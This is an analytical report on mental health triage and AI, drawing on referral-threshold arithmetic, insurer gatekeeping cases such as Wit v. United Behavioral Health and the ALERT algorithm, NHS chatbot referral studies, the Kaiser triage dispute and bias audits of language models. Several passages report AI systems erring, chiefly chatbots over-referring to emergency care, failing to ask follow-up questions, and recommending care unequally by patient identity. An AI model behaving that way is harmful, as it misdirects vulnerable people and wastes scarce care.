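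| What the person needs | People | Rated as emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate care | 100 | 94 |
| Care within 24 to 48 hours | 900 | 428 |
| Less urgent care or none | 9,000 | assumed to be 0 |

The assistant sends 522 people to emergency care, of whom 94 need it at once. The positive predictive value is at most 18%, because some of the 9,000 milder cases would surely get an emergency rating too. If 1% of them did, another 90 people would go to emergency care and the figure would fall to about 15%.

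All 428 need an assessment within two days, so the assistant would be right to tell them to get help soon. The mistake is sending them to a service meant for people who can't wait until morning, which would then receive about five times as many people as there were emergencies.

Whether these referrals do more good than harm depends on *V*. With *B* at 100, the 94 people with true emergencies gain 9,400 points in total. If each of the 522 slots would have been worth 5 points to someone else, others lose 2,610 points and the referrals are clearly worthwhile. If each would have been worth 20, others lose 10,440 and the referrals do slightly more harm than good. The second result assumes that the other 428 people referred gain nothing from emergency care. If each of them gained more than about 2.4 points, perhaps because a hospital doctor booked them a prompt appointment, the referrals would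 be worthwhile even at 20 points per slot.

The mix of cases is invented, and the error rates come from simulated patients, so they may not hold for real users.

### How human gatekeepers decide

Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run services, has models of gatekeepers who either solve a problem themselves or refer it to a specialist. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) analyses a gatekeeper who diagnoses each customer's problem and is less likely to solve it the more complex it is. The paper calculates how often the gatekeeper should refer, given the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist.

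In a simplified example, a specialist costs 100 and the gatekeeper's own attempt costs 10. If the attempt fails, the customer sees the specialist anyway, and the delay does harm equivalent to another 20. The expected total for trying first is 10 plus 120 times the chance of failure, which is less than the 100 for going straight to the specialist as long as the chance of failure is below 75%. If the delay does harm equivalent to 900, the chance of failure has to be below 9%. This is why an assistant can reasonably try to calm exam nerves itself, but should involve a person quickly when someone mentions suicide.

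Shumsky and Pinker also considered a gatekeeper who knows how hard each case is while the employer doesn't. They showed that bonuses tied only to the referral rate do not always produce the best result, and that the employer may also need to reward the number of customers served. A regulator that set a target referral rate for assistants would face a similar problem, because a company could meet the target by referring the wrong people.

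In models of this kind, gatekeepers usually refer at the same rate however busy they are. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) tested this assumption with five years of records from a British maternity unit, covering 16,355 births. The gatekeepers were midwives, who could call in a doctor. Mothers whose labour had been induced were 14.2% more likely to have a doctor-led delivery in very busy periods (1.90 mothers per midwife) than in very quiet ones (0.39). In the busy periods, mothers whose labour had started by itself were 28.8% less likely to get an epidural, a form of pain relief that takes up a lot of staff time. The midwives earned fixed salaries, so money doesn't explain these differences.

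Emergency doctors also refer more when they are busy. Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2017), in *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, studied more than 350,000 visits to a British emergency department. For each standard deviation increase in crowding, avoidable hospital admissions rose by 7.7%. Wrongful discharges, where a patient went home but came back within a week and needed admission, fell by 3.3%, though the evidence for that fall is weaker. The researchers think the doctors feared sending a sick patient home more than admitting a healthy one. Under pressure they admitted patients more readily, which filled hospital beds when demand was already high. A company that worries only about missed emergencies would have the same bias even when clinicians weren't busy.

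Crowding in the service that receives the patients has the opposite effect. The two papers cite earlier studies in which hospitals admitted fewer patients to intensive care, or moved them out sooner, when the unit was full. Human gatekeepers therefore respond both to their own workload and to crowding in the service they refer to. An assistant doesn't get tired on a busy night, so it should avoid the distortion that comes from workload, but it won't know that the ward is full unless someone tells it.

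The emergency department partly addressed this problem with a unit where an experienced doctor could observe uncertain cases for up to 24 hours before deciding whether to admit them. For every 1,000 patients, the unit prevented an estimated 93 avoidable admissions and 12 wrongful discharges. The researchers calculated that moving its staff and beds back to the front line would have helped less. A crisis counsellor or a nurse on a phone line could do the same for the 522 people in the example by talking to each of them and deciding who needs a hospital that night. Both studies concern physical medicine at single hospitals, so the effects may differ in size in psychiatry.

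### Is risk prediction good enough to ration care?

The threshold rule needs an estimate of *p*, and many clinicians think nobody can estimate suicide risk well enough to decide who gets care. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of 53 studies, supports this view. The algorithms identified between 45% and 82% of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm. Of the people they flagged, only 6% to 17% had either outcome. For populations where these outcomes are rare, the review's figure is 0.1%. Even a flag that multiplies someone's odds by ten raises a risk of one in 10,000 to only about one in 1,000.

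False alarms matter less if a flag leads only to an offer of extra help. Using a low score to refuse help is more dangerous, because between 18% and 55% of the people who came to harm had not been flagged.

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, advises staff in its self-harm guideline not to use risk tools or labels of low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. Its committee concluded that the tools are inaccurate, that the labels wrongly imply a fixed level of risk, and that denying care because of them could lead to more self-harm. NICE says staff should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

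NHS England's April 2025 guidance for mental health practitioners, *Staying safe from suicide*, calls the continued use of fixed risk categories "unacceptable". Suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and many people who act on them had no plan to do so shortly beforehand. Of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact.

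That last figure suggests that a low rating is a poor reason to send someone away, since most of the deaths occur in that group. The ratings could still be informative. If staff rated 95% of all patients as low or no risk, the remaining 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths, and their death rate would be almost five times that of the rest.

Some psychiatrists want to go further than the NHS England guidance. In *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025) welcomed the guidance but objected that it still calls for a "risk formulation", a written account of what makes a person more or less safe. They fear that clinicians will still be predicting risk under another name, and would rather base care on need and distress.

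The main reply is that some priority rule is unavoidable when more people want appointments than can have them. First come, first served is also a rule, and it favours people with the time and energy to keep calling. Existing guidance also relies on judgments of urgency. NICE tells family doctors to prioritise a referral when distress is high or rising, self-harm is becoming more frequent, or the person asks for more support. NHS England wants practitioners to tell colleagues how concerned they are and over what period, for example that they are very worried about someone's safety today.

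I think the reply answers the argument for banning all ranking, but not the narrower objection to refusing someone care because of a score. In the threshold rule, *p* is the chance that someone needs acute care now. A clinician can partly observe that need by asking about sleep, food, safety and suicidal thoughts. Predicting a death months ahead is much harder. An assistant could use its estimate of *p* to decide which service to mention first and how strongly to recommend it, and still tell anyone who asks how to reach a clinician. It shouldn't treat a low estimate as proof that someone is safe.

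### Should a private assistant consider capacity at all?

If the assistant considered only Dana's interests, the rule would replace *V* with the burden of a referral on her, such as the bill, the hours in a waiting room and the fear of a hospital admission. Suppose this burden comes to 2 points. The threshold is then 0.02, so the assistant would refer her at a 10% chance of acute need, however long the queue is. The burden on her still limits how readily the assistant should refer. NHS England warns that fear of hospital often keeps people from disclosing suicidal thoughts, so people may tell an assistant about fewer crises if it sends them to hospital too readily.

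The case for including *V* is strongest for a company with a billion users. The next person in the queue may well be another of its users, so a default that helps each user a little but harms the others could leave them all waiting longer. A friend's advice to one person doesn't have this effect.

But Dana would reasonably expect the advice to be for her benefit, and she might confide less if she knew that the assistant was weighing her needs against those of strangers. The company also knows little about those strangers, and nobody has given it the authority to choose between them. The clinic is better placed to choose, because it can assess everyone who asks for an appointment and see the most urgent cases first. If the assistant has already held some people back, the clinic won't know about them and can't correct the mistake.

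Yamin and colleagues argue that no single weighting of the two errors is correct, because a crowded city hospital and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably weigh them differently. They recommend that a system ask about the user's priorities or apply a clearly stated default that puts safety first. Dana could say how she feels about a wasted trip, but she can't see the queue either, so the assistant couldn't learn *V* by asking her.

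Information about capacity can still serve Dana's own interests. When ambulance crews are considering an alternative to hospital for someone who has self-harmed, NICE advises them to assess the person's immediate safety and which other services are available and accessible at that time. An assistant could do the same, and suggest a counsellor who is free on Thursday ahead of a slightly more suitable one with a seven-week wait. Sending the 428 urgent cases to a next-day clinic, where one exists, would spare them a night in an emergency department and leave more room for the 94 who need it. Dana's interests conflict with those of other patients only when every suitable service is full. Then the assistant should probably still refer her, tell her honestly about the wait, suggest what she can do in the meantime, and leave the clinic to decide whom to see first.

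## What happened when health insurers controlled access to mental health care?

In the United States, insurers often pay for mental health care, and for decades they have practised *managed care*, in which the payer also influences what treatment people get, from whom and for how long. Managed care sharply cut spending on mental health. It also let the country's largest health insurer restrict treatment in ways that a federal court and several regulators found unlawful.

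### The tools

Suppose Dana has insurance through her employer and wants weekly therapy. Under some plans, she must first see a family doctor, who decides whether to refer her to a specialist. The insurer may require *prior authorisation*, meaning it must approve the treatment before it will pay. Once she is in therapy, the insurer may carry out a *utilisation review*, in which its staff look at how often she goes and why. It can stop paying if they decide she no longer needs the sessions.

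Dana's employer may also have hired a specialist company to manage her mental health coverage separately from the rest of her insurance, an arrangement called a *carve-out*. That company typically has a *restricted network* of therapists who have agreed to its prices. If Dana sees a therapist outside the network, she pays more or covers the full bill herself.

These tools spread because mental health spending was growing faster than other health spending. *Management of Mental Health and Substance Abuse Services* (Mechanic, 1995) attributes the rising demand partly to patients' growing acceptance of psychiatric care and to state laws that required some insurance coverage for it. Mechanic also thought the growth made up for years of neglect. A later fall in spending could therefore mean that insurers had removed waste or brought back some of the neglect.

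### What managed care saved

In the early 1990s, Massachusetts brought managed care into its Medicaid programme, public insurance for people on low incomes. Callahan, Shepard and colleagues (1995) found in *Mental health/substance abuse treatment in managed care* that spending on mental health and addiction treatment was 22% lower than they predicted it would have been without managed care. This prediction is a weaker basis for the figure than a comparison with similar patients outside the programme.

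A private employer's carve-out had a larger effect. *Costs and Use of Mental Health Services Before and After Managed Care* (Goldman, McCulloch and Sturm, 1998) followed the employer for nine years. Its mental health costs had been rising by about 30% a year before the carve-out. They fell by more than 40% in the first year of the carve-out and kept declining slowly for the next six. If costs had instead risen by another 30% in that first year, the employer would have paid more than twice as much.

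The researchers found that reduced initial access didn't explain the fall. The savings must have come from shorter or less intensive treatment, cheaper clinicians or lower prices, which are not equally good for patients. A lower price for the same session doesn't harm patients, at least until therapists start leaving the network. Stopping at eight sessions is harmless for some people but a serious loss for others, and researchers can't distinguish between these groups using spending data.

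*Use of Psychiatrists, Psychologists, and Master's-Level Therapists in Managed Behavioral Health Care* cites an earlier study of depressed patients who were already seeing mental health specialists. Only a third of those in prepaid managed care saw a psychiatrist regularly, about half the rate among those with traditional insurance. Psychiatrists cost about three times as much as primary care clinicians for comparable patients, but psychiatrists' patients were more likely to get suitable medication or any counselling.

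Some of the savings may also have come from shifting costs to others. According to *Medicaid Managed Care and the Distribution of Societal Costs for Persons With Severe Mental Illness*, managed care contains the costs a plan covers, but state mental health services, the criminal justice system and patients' families may end up providing care that the plan no longer does.

Gatekeeping by family doctors has a better record than gatekeeping by insurers. Imperial College London's *Impact of GP gatekeeping on quality of care, health outcomes, health care use, and spending* summarises a review of studies that linked it to better preventive care, more appropriate referrals, fewer hospital stays and less use of specialists, but also to more visits to the family doctor. One study found worse outcomes for cancer patients. These are associations, mostly from physical medicine, but it makes sense that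 a doctor who sees the patient and will see them again would coordinate care better than a reviewer on the phone.

### Wit v. United Behavioral Health

In 2014, patients and their families sued United Behavioral Health, the part of UnitedHealth Group that manages mental health benefits, for refusing to cover treatment such as residential care for mental illness or addiction. Its reviewers judged whether treatment was necessary using guidelines the company had written. The 2014 version allowed admission to any level of care only if "acute changes" in the patient's condition ruled out less intensive care. A person who had been severely depressed for years but had not recently worsened would have struggled to meet that test.

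After a trial, Judge Joseph Spero ruled in 2019 that the guidelines were stricter than generally accepted standards of care. He later ordered the company to reprocess about 67,000 denied claims and appointed a special master to supervise it for ten years, according to Wagner Law Group (2024). The Kennedy Forum, an advocacy group that filed briefs against the company, puts the number of patients at about 50,000, half of them children.

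Reprocessing meant deciding each claim again under better criteria, and a claim might have been refused again. The plaintiffs had chosen not to ask the court to decide who was owed treatment, because that would have required reviewing each patient separately. The 67,000 is therefore a count of refusals that relied on faulty guidelines, and nobody knows how many of those patients should have received the care.

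The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned most of this in three successive opinions. In the last, *David Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), the judges reasoned that the insurance plans excluded treatment that fell short of accepted standards but never promised to cover all treatment that met them. They therefore reversed the ruling on denied benefits, but left open a narrower claim that the company had broken its duty to write the guidelines loyally and carefully.

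Spero upheld that claim in August 2025. In his *Amended Remedies Order* of 3 February 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), he declared that the company's financial interests had tainted the guidelines and that its misconduct was "willful and systematic". The guidelines concentrated on stabilising crises and neglected the underlying illness. They moved patients to less intensive care whenever that was safe, even if it was likely to be less effective. The company had also lied to Connecticut's regulators about its addiction criteria.

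The order bars the company from using its old guidelines to judge whether care meets accepted standards, and for five years any replacement must reflect those standards accurately. It doesn't require the company to reprocess any claims. In June 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for up to $33 million in fees and expenses, according to Law360's *Wit et al v. UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company et al*. Patients may benefit more from state law, because California and several other states have written Spero's account of accepted standards into statutes that the appeals court's ruling doesn't affect.

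One of those standards is that a clinician who is unsure how much care a patient needs should choose more. In terms of the threshold rule, this sets a low threshold and leaves out *V*, the value of the slot to the next person. That is reasonable in a dispute over whether an insurer must pay, but the court didn't have to consider what happens when there aren't enough beds for everyone whose insurer agrees to pay.

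### The algorithms that flagged too much therapy

United also used software to find patients it thought were getting too much therapy. ProPublica (2024) described the system, called ALERT, using internal documents, court records and interviews with former employees. It had more than 50 algorithms at one point and flagged up to 15% of patients in outpatient treatment. Two sessions a week for six weeks could trigger it, as could more than 20 sessions in six months. Weekly therapy comes to about 26 sessions in six months, so the second rule could flag patients on an ordinary schedule.

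After a case was flagged, a "care advocate", a licensed practitioner working for the company, phoned the therapist and asked why the treatment should continue. An advocate who wasn't satisfied with the answer referred the case to a psychologist, who could end coverage. Regulators alleged that the company expected advocates to either get the treatment changed or refer the therapist for this second review in 20% of cases. They also alleged that the referral rate once reached 40% and that the reviews tended to last less than 12 minutes.

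New York's attorney general and the US Department of Labor found that United had denied claims worth $8 million for more than 34,000 therapy sessions in New York between 2013 and 2020. Some patients ended up in hospital after losing coverage. The regulators did not specifically address whether the denials met medical guidelines, so some of the sessions may have been unnecessary. They based their case on the 2008 parity law, which forbids insurers to limit mental health care more strictly than other medical care.

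United settled in 2021 for about $15.7 million without admitting liability, and agreed to stop using ALERT to limit care, according to Insurance Journal (2021). The settlement also covered accusations that United had underpaid for out-of-network therapy. The American Hospital Association reports that $10 million of the total went towards private class-action claims.

The settlement applied only to plans that those two regulators oversaw, and more than 50 state and federal bodies each supervise some part of United's business. ProPublica found a successor programme running in about 20 state Medicaid programmes, with a nearly identical script and the same phone number. It flagged people who had more than 30 sessions in eight months, a threshold that weekly therapy would also exceed. United told ProPublica that the new programme was separate from ALERT and complied with the law. It also said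 that one category of review was voluntary for therapists and could not lead to a denial.

Ed Jones, who helped develop ALERT at a company that later merged with United, said it was originally meant to save lives. It identified patients at risk of suicide or substance use, but United later used it to find people who were using too much therapy. An AI company could similarly repurpose a classifier that detects distress in chatbot conversations, and users would see no difference on the screen.

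### Directories full of unavailable therapists

An insurer can also limit care without refusing it. In 2022 and 2023, staff from the New York attorney general's office phoned nearly 400 mental health providers in the directories of 13 insurers. The callers posed as relatives of a depressed person or parents of a struggling teenager. ProPublica reported that 86% of the providers were unreachable, outside the network or not accepting new patients. People call such directories *ghost networks*.

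If each call had a 14% chance of success, Dana would need about seven calls on average to find a therapist. There would still be a 22% chance that she had found nobody after ten calls. On each call she would also have to explain herself to a stranger or a voicemail system, which is hard for someone who is depressed and hasn't slept.

Other checks found lower but still high error rates. Arizona's insurance regulator called 580 providers listed as accepting new patients and could not schedule an appointment with 37% of them. Federal inspectors later examined 60 plans in five states. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *Private Medicare, Medicaid programs used mental health 'ghost networks'* reports that 55% of the mental health professionals listed by Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of public insurance for older and disabled people, were not treating any of the plan's members.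 The figure for privately managed Medicaid plans was 28%.

An inactive therapist might be willing to treat members but have none yet. But the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Many Medicare Advantage and Medicaid Managed Care Plans Have Limited Behavioral Health* concluded that most of the inactive providers should not have been on the lists. Providers blamed low payment and paperwork for their reluctance to work with the plans. An insurer that pays therapists poorly can therefore reduce treatment without denying a claim.

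Insurers reply that clinicians move, retire, fill their appointments and forget to update their details. Newsday's *Health insurers not providing adequate mental health coverage, attorney general says* reports that one company said demand had surged and that it ran a 24-hour hotline connecting members with providers who had openings. These explanations probably account for many individual errors, but they are less convincing for EmblemHealth, a New York insurer that promised in 2011 to correct its directory. In the 2023 report, 82% of the EmblemHealth providers callers tried were unavailable, and the insurer's own checks produced similar results.

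EmblemHealth agreed in February 2026 to pay $2.5 million, without admitting the findings. ProPublica reports that it must also compensate customers who paid for outside care because they couldn't get an appointment, correct directory errors within two business days of learning of them, and check every listing every 90 days. Penalties this large are unusual. MVP Health Care, another insurer, paid New York $250,000, according to Rivkin Radler's *OIG Report Exposes "Ghost Networks" Across U.S*. Most states have not fined anyone for directory errors since 2019.

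An assistant that searched these directories for Dana would repeat their errors. To do better, it would need information on which therapists had openings this month, which the insurers often don't have.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Federal enforcement of parity has since weakened. According to Thomson Reuters, a 2024 rule would have made insurers evaluate their own restrictions on mental health care much more extensively. An employers' group challenged the rule in court, and in May 2025 the U.S. Department of Labor and two other departments announced that they would not enforce its new requirements while they reconsidered them. On 30 March 2026 the departments told the court that they would not defend the rule and promised to propose a replacement by the end of the year, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOL Signals Continued MHPAEA Enforcement Amid Rulemaking Reset*. The 2008 law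 still applies, but for now insurers have to do less to show that they comply.

Regulators have also responded to insurers' use of algorithms outside mental health. The news outlet STAT investigated how UnitedHealth used a flawed algorithm's predictions to cut off rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage patients. Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* credits STAT's series with prompting new federal rules. One popular safeguard is to require a human clinician to make every denial. This would have done little about ALERT, where a psychologist already made the final decision, often in under 12 minutes and on cases the software had selected.

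### Is an assistant like an insurer?

Insurers and AI companies differ most in their financial incentives. In some of the plans in the Wit case, United both decided what to cover and paid for it, so each refusal saved it money. Private Medicaid insurers often receive a fixed sum per member and may keep some of what they don't spend. OpenAI saves nothing when Dana goes without a therapist, because it would never have paid for one. It could have other reasons to give her bad advice, such as referral fees, but there is no reason to expect it to share the insurers' bias towards too little care. In tests with simulated patients, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots mostly erred towards too much urgency.

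An assistant also can't forbid treatment, whereas United could stop paying for therapy that a patient was already having and wanted to continue. Some patients then had to choose between paying the full price and stopping. An assistant's bad advice is more like a ghost network than a denied claim, because bad advice and ghost networks both leave people free to seek care but may lead them to give up. United's voluntary reviews are similar, since those conversations couldn't lead to a denial. The company expected its whole effort to manage "outliers" to contribute to savings of up to $52 million. ProPublica doesn't report how much of that would come from the voluntary reviews, which would help show how much pressure alone can reduce treatment.

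Insurers and assistants know different things about a patient. ALERT had claims data, including diagnosis codes and the number of sessions, and its staff could question the therapist. An assistant has none of this unless Dana supplies it, but it may know that she thinks her family would be better off without her, which she has told nobody else. Spero's order describes good practice as an assessment that draws on many kinds of information about the patient. Both a session count and a single remark in a request for help with an email fall well short of that. The assistant could immediately ask Dana more questions, but chatbots in simulated conversations often didn't.

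Insurers' decisions are easier for outsiders to examine than an AI assistant's advice. Each refusal left a record, and lawyers used those records to assemble a class of tens of thousands of people, while regulators used them to count 34,000 sessions. But refused patients couldn't see the algorithm behind the decision, and the Department of Labor told ProPublica that complaints from patients and providers had not prompted its investigation (CMS and U.S. Department of Labor (2024) published the full replies). Dana can reread all of an assistant's advice, but only the company can see whether the assistant gave the same poor advice to 100,000 other people. To count missing referrals, outsiders would need access to conversations that users have good reason to keep private.

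The insurer's patient also has the advantage of a right to appeal, though it is a smaller advantage than it seems. Members of a health plan can ask it to reconsider a refusal, and may have to do so before they can sue. The Ninth Circuit sent the Wit case back partly to settle whether this requirement applied. The earliest refusals in that case date from 2011, and 15 years later the patients had won better rules for other people but no new decision on their own claims. Dana can get a second opinion on an assistant's advice in a minute by phoning a nurse or asking a different chatbot, but she won't get a refusal letter that prompts her to do so.

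Most of these differences depend on Dana's assistant having no connection to her insurer or clinic. If her health plan used the same model to run its intake, the model's answer could determine whether she got an appointment, and the plan would save money whenever she didn't.

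## Who gains and who loses when AI screens people for mental health services?

Some clinics and health plans already use software to screen new mental health patients. This software can affect people more directly than Dana's assistant can, because its output goes into their records or determines which appointment they get. In England, a chatbot that collects information for clinicians seems to have brought in more people from minority groups. In California, a union alleges that a health plan has replaced its clinicians with clerks and an automated questionnaire.

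### A chatbot at the entrance to NHS Talking Therapies

NHS Talking Therapies is England's free psychological treatment service for anxiety and depression. People can refer themselves without seeing a family doctor, and 70% of referrals in 2021 came this way, according to *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024). Limbic, a London company, sells NHS services a chatbot called Limbic Access that replaces the referral form. NHS England's *Using an AI chatbot to streamline mental health referrals* reports that patients find the form off-putting.

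*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that appears when someone opens a mental health service's website. It checks that the person is the right age and lives in the right area, then collects contact details and other basic information. That is enough for a referral, but the chatbot also asks whether the person will answer questions about their symptoms, and about 97% do. The questions include the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, standard questionnaires that score depression and anxiety.

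A clinician then assesses the patient and decides on treatment. The chatbot turns people away for their age or address but never for their symptoms. It still has some influence over care, because the provider in this study used the scores to decide how long each assessment would last.

The main evidence on access comes from a 2024 study by Habicht and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, an independent appraisal by The Mental Elf, explains that the researchers compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that kept an online form, matching them on referral numbers, recovery rates and waiting times. They counted about 129,400 referrals in total in the three months before and after the launch.

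| Change in referrals | Services with the chatbot | Matched services |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +15% | +6% |
| Asian and Asian British people | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British people | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary people | +179% | −5% |

The 15% increase is probably too low. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070, or 17.5%, and dividing the increase by the later total gives 15%. If referrals to the chatbot services had grown only as fast as those to the matched services, there would have been about 3,500 fewer, or roughly 85 fewer per service each month.

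Matching makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. But the chatbot was not randomly assigned, and services that chose to buy it may also have been trying to reach more people in other ways. The 179% figure also needs some caution, because a few extra people can be a large percentage increase in a small group. Gilbert, in *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms*, a discussion paper for the UK charity Centre for Mental Health, links this increase to users being able to choose whether to state that they were non-binary. Some of it may therefore come from better recording of gender.

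Habicht and colleagues also analysed comments from 42,332 chatbot users. People from gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human more often than men and women did, while Asian and Black users more often wrote that the process had made them realise they needed treatment. The comments averaged only 51 characters, so we can't learn much from them about people's reasons. In interviews for *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, bisexual and gender-minority participants also preferred referring themselves because it was more anonymous and let them avoid judgement. But as Sin points out, an ordinary web form has no human in it either, so the absence of a human can't be the whole reason the chatbot did better.

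The 2024 study's six authors all worked on the 2023 study too, which discloses that some of its authors developed and sold the chatbot. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, the researchers' post about the 2024 results, calls the chatbot "our digital front door". No independent team has repeated either study yet.

### Did the extra referrals lead to care?

Sin's main worry is that the chatbot adds people to the queue without increasing the number who get good treatment. Habicht and colleagues found no significant change in waiting times, but they followed the services for only three months after the launch. Patients in the 2023 study waited an average of more than 75 days for their first treatment session, so many of the extra patients might not have started treatment before the follow-up ended.

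Minority patients can also miss out on care after they are referred. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* examined four boroughs of south London (IAPT is the programme's former name). Most minority groups were less likely than White British people to get an assessment after referral, and those who got one were less likely to have a treatment session. A 40% increase in referrals of Black patients could therefore produce a smaller increase in treatment.

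Rollwage and colleagues did look at what happened after referral, using records of 64,862 patients at nine services run by one provider:

| | Referred by chatbot | Referred in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Length of clinical assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
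| Recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

A referral form is unlikely to have doubled the recovery rate. The patients chose how to refer themselves, and those who used the chatbot had slightly milder conditions. The researchers adjusted for severity but had no information on the age, sex or ethnicity of the patients who didn't use the chatbot, and they acknowledge that chatbot users may have been more motivated.

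The researchers thought the chatbot helped mainly by giving clinicians information about symptoms before the assessment, but their data suggest that something else was also involved. Among users who skipped the symptom questions, 46.9% recovered, compared with 58.7% of those who answered them. The information can therefore account for only about 12 of the 31 percentage points between the chatbot group and everyone else. The researchers reply that services with the chatbot also improved their overall recovery rates compared with matched services, which would be unlikely if the chatbot had merely attracted patients who were easier to treat. That argument is reasonable, but only a randomised trial could settle the question.

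The claim that assessments became shorter is more believable, because the clinician no longer has to go through the questionnaires. Saving 12.7 minutes for each of 21,568 patients frees about 4,600 hours of clinicians' time. A service could use those hours to treat more patients or to employ fewer clinicians.

### Chatbots for people already in the queue

A chatbot might also support people while they wait. In a randomised trial published in March 2026, researchers tested the mental health chatbot Wysa with patients waiting for Talking Therapies in London. They screened 2,161 patients and invited 625, but only 76 entered the trial, and the researchers lost contact with 30 of those. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points in the group with Wysa and 2.59 in the group without it. Participants found the app easy to use, though its limited conversation put some of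 them off. The trial gives no evidence that Wysa treats depression, but it was too small to rule out a useful effect.

Wysa also sells a referral assistant, which the company says uses fixed rules to choose its questions, flags urgent matters for a clinician, and does not suggest a diagnosis.

In eMHIC's *From Promise to Practice*, Wysa writes that it adjusted where its chatbot directed people in one NHS trust according to local referral backlogs. Unlike ChatGPT, a clinic's own chatbot can avoid sending people to a full service, but it could also leave them unaware of a service because it is full. Wysa gives no results that would show which happened.

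### The dispute at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente insures patients and provides their care, so it could save money by directing them to cheaper treatment. In July 2026, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), which represents about 2,400 of Kaiser's mental health staff in Northern California, filed a complaint with state and federal regulators. According to NUHW (2026), people who phoned for mental health care used to speak to a licensed therapist for 10 to 15 minutes. The therapist asked about their history and safety, then sent them to an emergency room or booked them an urgent or routine appointment.

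The union alleges that since January 2024, clerks without a clinical licence have screened callers, typically in less than three minutes. The clerks read out set questions, and an algorithm determines where the caller goes. NUHW (2025), an earlier complaint, described a patient whose symptoms were so severe by the later intake assessment that the therapist had to arrange a psychiatric hold. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported similar allegations about Kaiser in Southern California, where the clerks use an algorithm called Lucet. California lets unlicensed staff ask callers questions but forbids them to use the answers to decide when a caller needs to see a clinician.

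The 2026 complaint is mainly about an online "e-visit" for anxiety and depression, which Kaiser introduced in 2023. Patients answer 15 multiple-choice questions and get a recommendation, such as virtual therapy, a class or a self-care app. The union had people complete the e-visit four times with answers of differing severity, and recommendations appeared within seconds. The union concludes that no clinician could have reviewed the answers first, although Kaiser says on its website that a health professional reviews them and that patients get a reply within four hours.

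The questions listed in the complaint also omit the ninth item of the PHQ-9, which is about suicidal thoughts. The opening page tells people who are thinking of harming themselves to phone their local clinic. If Dana hurried past that page, she could answer questions about sleep and worry and get a recommendation without being asked about suicidal thoughts. Limbic Access does include that question, and patients at the provider Rollwage and colleagues studied couldn't book an assessment through the chatbot until they had answered the clinical questions.

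Kaiser disputes the union's account. It told CalMatters that the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity" (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026). It told KQED that every screen shows a number for reaching a live person, and that its clerks know to pass emergencies to clinical staff (*‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*).

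Regulators haven't ruled on the e-visit, but California's Department of Managed Health Care told CalMatters that it was investigating. The department had earlier found delays in care, for which Kaiser agreed in 2023 to pay a $50 million fine and invest $150 million in improvements. Kaiser's settlements over access to behavioural treatment since 2023, including one with the US Department of Labor, total more than $231 million. The company told KQED that it now consistently meets the state's standards for timely care. It still has to report on its progress, as it did in Kaiser Permanente's *Quarterly Report for Q4 2025* (2026).

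Nobody has yet shown that Kaiser uses AI to triage these patients, at least in the sense of a system that learns from data. The union describes a questionnaire with automatic scoring, which programmers could have written decades ago, and Kaiser hasn't explained the technology. The distinction may not matter legally, because the state law the union cites covers "artificial intelligence, algorithms, or other software tools" alike. For patients too, whether a clinician checks the recommendation matters more than whether the software learns from data.

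Both sides have money at stake. The union made its complaint during contract negotiations, when it was seeking a promise that AI would not replace therapists, and its members had held a one-day strike over the issue in March. Kaiser called the union's claim about replacement false, according to AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns*. *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI* (Gokhale, 2026) reports that the city's Board of Supervisors sided with the workers in a resolution. The resolution puts political pressure on Kaiser but is not a finding about patient safety.

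Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist and union negotiator, told CalMatters that patients now reach her with more severe symptoms because the new system wrongly classified them as able to wait. Researchers could check this against Kaiser's records, which should show how often therapists found at the first appointment that a patient had needed more urgent care, and whether that happened less often when licensed clinicians did the triage.

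### When only the patient's identity or wording changes

A screening system can also treat people unequally even when everyone uses it. Researchers check for this with *bias audits*, in which they give a model the same medical facts several times and change only who the patient is or how the patient writes.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025), one of the largest studies of such bias, tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real. Each case had one version without a label and 31 that identified the patient as, for instance, Black, homeless or wealthy. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQ+. For some LGBTQ+ labels, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as the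 clinical facts justified. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as wealthy.

An unnecessary psychiatric assessment uses up a scarce appointment and can distract a doctor from a physical illness. The cases came from emergency medicine and stated the patient's identity outright, so the results may not carry over to a conversation like Dana's, where a model has to infer the person's identity or respond without that information.

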